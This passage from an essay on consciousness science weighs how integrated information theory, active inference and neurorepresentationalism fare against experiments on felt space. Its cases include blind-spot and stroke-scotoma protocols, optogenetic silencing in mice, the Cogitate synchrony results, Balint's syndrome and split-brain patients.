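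Integrated information theory ties felt space to the connections within grids of cortical neurons, so a gap in the grid should alter felt space whatever the rest of the brain has learned. On the predictive theories, felt space depends on a model that the brain keeps correcting. Someone with a damaged visual cortex still reaches for cups and walks through doorways, and the brain can use each mistake to improve the model. If the model represents two cups as 30 cm apart, losing the neurons for the place between them may not matter much.

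### Making two places seem closer

In a 2017 experiment, Chen Song, Haun and Tononi tried to strengthen the connections between cortical neurons by repeatedly flashing two points at the same time. Points further out then seemed closer together. On the strip of sky from A to H, this is like training D and E and finding that C and F also seem closer together, as we would expect if the connection between C and F runs through D and E. The effect was much weaker when the two trained points were very close together, or too far apart for the sideways connections in the visual cortex to reach.

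This pattern fits the theory well, but the researchers measured people's judgements, not their neural connections. A predictive theory can also explain much of the pattern. In ordinary life, neighbouring places often light up together because one object covers both, so a brain that has learned this could treat repeated joint flashes as evidence that two places are close. C and F would also seem closer, since the distance between them includes the distance from D to E. The limit on how far apart the trained places can be is harder to explain this way, unless the learning depends on the same short connections.

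### Judging distances across the blind spot

The INTREPID project uses differences in wiring that people already have. It is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which supporters of rival theories design experiments together and record in advance what each theory predicts. Tononi represents integrated information theory, Karl Friston active inference, and Cyriel Pennartz neurorepresentationalism. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness (INTREPID)* (2025), the collaborators can't change their predictions once an experiment has started, and a second laboratory repeats each experiment.

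Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, describe three experiments with 32 participants each. When someone uses only their left eye, the neurons for that eye's blind spot get no signals from the eye and depend on neighbouring neurons and later visual areas. There also seems to be less visual cortex for the blind spot than for other regions. Integrated information theorists therefore expect people to experience less space there.

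Participants wear glasses with one red and one green lens, which let the experimenters show a shape to one eye at a time. An eye tracker stops the trial if the person looks more than 2° away from the centre. The experimenters also hide a coloured patch inside the blind spot, so anyone who notices the patch knows their eyes have moved.

In the distance task, participants see two pairs of dots and say which pair is closer together. Sometimes one pair straddles the blind spot. In the area task, they adjust a circle in the centre of their view until it looks as big as a dashed circle around the blind spot. In the motion task, a dot appears at four places in quick succession beside the blind spot, and they say which way its path seems to curve. If space near the blind spot has shrunk, a straight path might look bent.

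Participants make the same judgements away from the blind spot and with the other eye. The shapes don't touch the blind spot's edge, because if they did, the brain could fill in the gap and change what participants are judging.

Srimant Tripathy, who also works on the new study, measured perceived length and alignment across the blind spot with other colleagues in the 1990s. They were testing whether the visual system closes the gap by joining its two sides. If it did, two dots 9° apart on either side of the blind spot, which is roughly 5° wide, would look only about 4° apart. The distortions they found were too small to support this, and they concluded that the visual system compensates for the gap with little or no remaining distortion.

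A large contraction is therefore unlikely. But integrated information theorists haven't said how much smaller the space should seem, so even a slight contraction would support their theory. Neurorepresentationalism also allows for a slight contraction, because the brain might combine incomplete information from the line through the blind spot with better information from around it.

If less cortex means less felt space, the contraction should appear with either eye, since the person is using the same cortex. If it appeared only with the eye whose blind spot is involved, missing signals would explain it better than missing cortex. Integrated information theorists predict a contraction with the other eye too, but with low confidence.

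### Holes left by a stroke

*Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned, more direct test on people who have lost part of the visual cortex itself. The damage leaves a *scotoma*, or blind region, in the same part of both eyes' views. Laboratories in Wisconsin and Boston each aim to test 24 patients and a similar number of people without the damage.

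The most interesting patients have a blind region surrounded by working vision. According to integrated information theory, that part of their felt space no longer exists, so they shouldn't see a black or blurred patch there, and things on either side should seem closer together. According to active inference, they still represent the whole scene but see nothing in part of it.

The experimenters first map the blind region with a small flickering checkerboard, then choose three positions on each side of it. Patients see two dots on opposite sides of the blind region and two in a healthy part of their visual field, and say which pair is farther apart. A second task uses three dots, and a third uses a ring of dots around the blind region.

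The experimenters adjust the dots in the healthy part by a scale factor $\delta$. If $x$ is a dot's original position and $\bar{x}$ is the average position of the dots, its new position is

$$x' = \bar{x} + \delta\,(x - \bar{x})$$

With $\delta = 0.8$, for example, dots 10° apart become 8° apart. The probability that the patient judges these dots to be further apart than the ones across the hole is

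$$\psi(\delta) = \gamma + \frac{1 - 2\gamma}{1 + e^{-\beta(\delta - \delta_0)}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how well the patient can tell distances apart, and $\gamma$ allows for slips such as pressing the wrong button. $\delta_0$ is the point at which the two distances look equal. It is 1 if the space across the hole feels as wide as usual, and 0.8 if it feels a fifth narrower.

The theories make these predictions:

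| Theory | Distance across the blind spot | Precision at the blind spot | Distance across a scotoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Seems smaller | Lower, though not because of the theory itself | Seems smaller |
| Active inference | No bias | Lower | No bias |
| Neurorepresentationalism | No bias, or seems slightly smaller | Unchanged or slightly lower | No bias, or seems slightly smaller |

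Haun and colleagues plan to classify each patient separately. Contraction in most patients would favour integrated information theory, and no contraction in most would favour active inference. They would count a mixed result, with contraction in some patients but not others, in favour of neurorepresentationalism. But strokes damage different parts of the visual cortex, and some patients will have lost more of the grid than others, so we might also expect a mixed result if integrated information theory is right.

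The test may also be less sensitive than they suggest. In a simulation with 300 trials, the typical error in $\delta_0$ was 0.038, and they say the test would detect a shift of 0.063 in 95% of cases. A true shift of that size would put the estimate below 1 in 95% of cases, but the estimate could also fall slightly below 1 by chance when there is no shift. If we allow a 5% risk of a false alarm, only estimates at least 0.063 below 1 should count, and a true shift of 0.063 would produce one only about half the time. The contraction would have to be about twice as big, or an eighth of the distance, to show up in 95% of such patients.

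Some evidence of contraction already exists. Doctors have described patients to whom things crossing a blind region look squashed, which they call the "thin man" phenomenon. But Haun and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to assess how wide the space across a cortical scotoma seems. It tested two patients with vertical lines and didn't measure the effect precisely. Avinoam Safran and colleagues, who described the phenomenon in 1999, took it as a sign that the cortex had reorganised after the damage. If so, the squashing could come from neurons around the damaged area responding in new ways rather than from the missing part of the grid.

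Finding no contraction would also be ambiguous. Patients can see the edges of the screen, which might help them judge distances. They may also have learned that things on either side of the hole are further apart than they look, and corrected their answers without any change in felt space. The instruction to use whichever subjective impression makes the most sense to them doesn't rule this out.

The blind-spot protocol appeared in January 2026 and the scotoma protocol in November, but neither team has published results. Abbatecola and colleagues had expected theirs by the end of 2025. Haun and colleagues had tested many of their patients but were still recruiting when they submitted their protocol.

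### Silencing neurons that are already silent

Integrated information theory also predicts that disabling neurons would change the experience of space even if those neurons were already silent. Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues plan to test this in mice whose neurons they can switch off with light (*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, 2025).

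Two striped patches appear for a fifth of a second, one on each side of the mouse's view. The mouse has to lick a spout on the left or right, depending on whether the midpoint between the patches is left or right of center. On up to a third of the trials, the experimenters shine light on the left primary visual cortex, which processes the right half of the view. The light switches off only the neurons that don't respond to the patches.

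In the most informative arrangement, the midpoint is on the right, so the mouse should lick right. According to integrated information theory, switching off the other neurons should make the right half of the mouse's felt space collapse, so the mouse should lick left more often, towards the only patch it still sees. Takahashi and colleagues give the example of a mouse that normally licks right on 70% of trials and left on 20%. With the light on, it might lick right on 35% and left on 50%.

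By showing the patches on different backgrounds, they hope to vary how active the other neurons are before the light comes on:

| Activity before the light | Integrated information theory | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from none | More left licks | No change | No change |
| Too weak to affect other brain areas | More left licks | No change | No change |
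| Normal background activity | More left licks | More left licks | A change in either direction |

It is hard to see how the first prediction of integrated information theory could come true. A mouse licks because neurons make its muscles move, and those neurons respond to signals from other neurons. If the light affects only neurons that would have stayed silent anyway, the rest of the brain receives the same signals. The mouse should therefore lick as before, even if it has lost half of its felt space. An integrated information theorist might say that the mouse's experience causes the lick, but to change the licking, the experience would still have to change which neurons fire.

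If the mice licked left more often, the experimenters would first need to check that the neurons had been silent and that the light hadn't affected their neighbours. They plan to check both by recording from the brain, and to leave a margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around the neurons that respond to the patches.

If the mice behaved as usual, that wouldn't refute the theory either. The experimenters can't reliably switch off the silent parts of the smaller visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex, and those areas might still support a coarser felt space. Takahashi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a result alone. They had just begun collecting data when they published the design in February 2025, and they haven't published any results.

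### The synchrony that didn't last

In another adversarial collaboration, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium (2025) recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Integrated information theorists predicted that early visual areas would stay in synchrony with areas that respond to categories such as faces, for as long as a person saw the picture. A person sees a face at a particular place and with particular contours. According to the theory, the neurons that contribute these aspects should have overlapping causes and effects, so the theorists expected the neurons' activity to rise and fall together. The Cogitate Consortium didn't find sustained synchrony, and concluded that this contradicts the claim that connections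 within the network specify what a person experiences.

The theorists accept that the result doesn't support their prediction, but they think the experiment could have missed the synchrony. Only 12 of the electrodes inside patients' brains were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also say the analysis included recording sites that weren't active for the whole time the picture was visible. They had predicted synchrony in fast rhythms, and now point to signs of it in slower ones for about the first three-quarters of a second.

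The complaint about electrodes is reasonable, because 12 is very few. The appeal to slower rhythms is less convincing, because its proponents made it after seeing the data, and three-quarters of a second is only half the longest time a picture was visible.

Corcoran and colleagues distinguish predictions about a theory's core from predictions about its auxiliary parts. The link between overlapping causes and synchrony seems auxiliary, because Haun and Tononi's row of eight silent units has thousands of relations but no activity to synchronise. The failed prediction therefore counts less against the theory than the Cogitate Consortium suggests, but a success would also have supported it less.

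### A man who lost the space between things

A scotoma removes one region of the view, whereas people with *Balint's syndrome* seem to lose the layout of the whole scene. The syndrome usually follows damage to both parietal lobes. In the 1990s Lynn Robertson, Anne Treisman and colleagues studied a man they called RM, who developed it after two strokes. He could recognise an object in front of him, but he usually saw only one at a time. He couldn't say where it was or reach for it accurately, and he couldn't count more than one or two objects even when he knew there were more.

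When RM saw two coloured letters together, he often reported one in the colour of the other, even if he had ten seconds to look. He made far fewer of these mistakes when the letters appeared one after the other. This suggests that objectual unity depends partly on space, and that the brain joins a letter's colour to its shape by assigning both to the same place.

RM hadn't lost felt space completely. He could still recognise letters, whose parts have a spatial arrangement. He seemed to lack the wider expanse in which a letter has a position.

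This is awkward for integrated information theory if the grids for felt space are in the early visual areas, because the strokes spared RM's primary visual cortex. Haun and Tononi could say that the grids extend into the parietal lobes, or that RM still experienced the whole canvas but couldn't use it. Some evidence suggests that his brain had spatial information he couldn't report. He read the words "up" and "down" more slowly when their position in a box conflicted with their meaning, although he could only guess at the position. But information can affect how fast someone reads without being part of their experience.

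Neurorepresentationalism explains the case more easily. Pennartz holds that the parietal lobes help combine the senses, so losing these lobes should damage felt space even if the early visual areas are intact.

### What a split brain divides

The *corpus callosum* is the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere.

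In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum to control epilepsy. In a typical experiment, a patient stares at a dot while the word "key" flashes on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient says they saw "ring". But when they feel among hidden objects with their left hand, they pick out a key.

In a later experiment by Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, a chicken's claw appeared on the right of a patient's view and a snowy scene on the left. The patient's right hand chose a picture of a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, but he answered without hesitation. So people can confidently explain their behaviour as if they had a single point of view, even when they don't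 know some of the reasons for it.

Split-brain patients don't usually complain that half of their view is missing. While their eyes are still, the hemisphere that speaks receives visual signals from only the right half of the view, yet they don't describe an edge down the middle. We would expect this on Dennett's account of openness, because a hemisphere can lack information about the other half of the view without representing a limit.

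Sperry concluded that the operation creates two streams of consciousness. Outside the laboratory, however, patients walk, cook and hold conversations much as they did before. Sperry's supporters can reply that the hemispheres share a body and both receive much the same information once the eyes are free to move.

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that the classic findings don't hold for every patient. They tested two people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Both could report when something appeared anywhere in their visual field, and did much better than chance at indicating where and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech, even on trials where they were confident. But they couldn't tell whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception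 without creating two conscious perceivers.

Gazzaniga, Lukas Volz and colleagues disagreed. They pointed out that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and that patients learn to *cross-cue*. For example, the right hemisphere might start an eye movement towards an object, which gives the left hemisphere a clue about where the object is. The patients had also had many years to adapt.

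Neither side can easily explain the whole pattern. It isn't obvious why a cue that lets the patient name a square on the left doesn't also help them compare it with a square on the right, though perhaps the cues are too slow or too crude. But if one person consciously sees both squares, it is just as puzzling that they can't compare them. Pinto and colleagues could use Bayne and Chalmers's distinction to say that the two experiences have phenomenal unity without access unity. This is consistent, but the experiment then gives no direct evidence of phenomenal unity, because the patients' ability to answer with either hand is also a form of access.

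### How many fibres are enough

In 2025 Tyler Santander, Michael Miller and colleagues reported that a small part of the corpus callosum can maintain most of the coordination between the hemispheres. In patients with a complete cut, brain scans showed much less coordination, and behavioural tests revealed the usual signs of disconnection. Where surgeons had left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, coordination was close to normal and the signs of disconnection were absent.

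Integrated information theory can accommodate this. Tononi and Christof Koch have predicted that if someone gradually weakened the corpus callosum, a single experience would suddenly become two when each hemisphere became more irreducible than the whole. A small remnant of the callosum might be enough to prevent the split. But nobody can calculate where that threshold lies for a real brain, so the theory didn't predict that a centimetre would be enough. Pinto's patients are a problem for the theory if they really had one stream of consciousness, unless the remaining connections deeper in the brain can keep both hemispheres in a single complex.

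A functionalist can also explain why a few fibres are enough. If unity depends on a shared workspace or a shared model, the hemispheres need only exchange the information that each requires, and a narrow channel may carry enough of it. After a complete cut, the hemispheres still affect each other through deeper connections and the body. On Wiese's view, the patient's experience could therefore become less unified without splitting into two entirely separate experiences.

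The results are harder to reconcile with theories in which the brain's electromagnetic field integrates information. The hemispheres still lie side by side after the operation, so their fields still overlap. If overlapping fields were enough to integrate information, patients should be able to compare a shape on the left with one on the right, and their hemispheres should stay coordinated. A field theorist could say that the field unites the experiences without passing information between them. That would fit Pinto's conclusion, but the unity would then have no effect on what patients say or do.

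### Whether behaviour can show how many experiences there are

The experiment with "key" and "ring" is compatible with at least four views of what the patient experiences:

| View | Why the patient doesn't report both words |
|---|---|
| Two streams | No experience includes both words |
| One stream with limited access | One experience includes both, but the patient can't report or reason about them together |
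| Partial unity | Each word is experienced together with, say, the feeling of the body, but not with the other word |
| One switching stream | The patient experiences only one word at a time |

Tim Bayne has defended the last view, which lets him say that consciousness is always unified. He suggests that a split-brain patient has a single stream of consciousness that moves rapidly between the hemispheres, following the patient's attention. This is the easiest of the four views to test. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues found that split-brain patients searched displays spread across both halves of the visual field about twice as fast as displays on one side. People with an intact corpus callosum didn't show this advantage. The patients' hemispheres therefore seem to search at the same time instead of taking turns. Bayne could reply that the patients don't experience everything they search,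 but his view would then lose some of its appeal, because it was supposed to explain what they experience by what they attend to.

The other three views are much harder to distinguish by behaviour, because they can all allow the same flow of information between the hemispheres. Asking the patient doesn't help, because two streams might each seem complete, as Hurley's examples suggest, and a patient with a single stream can report only part of it at a time.

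Remembering both words later would not show that a person had experienced them together. Suppose doctors could block someone's corpus callosum for a minute, flash the two words, and then restore the connection. The person might say that they remember seeing both "key" and "ring". They could say this because a single experience had included both words, or because each hemisphere had stored one word and the restored fibres had since brought the two memories together.
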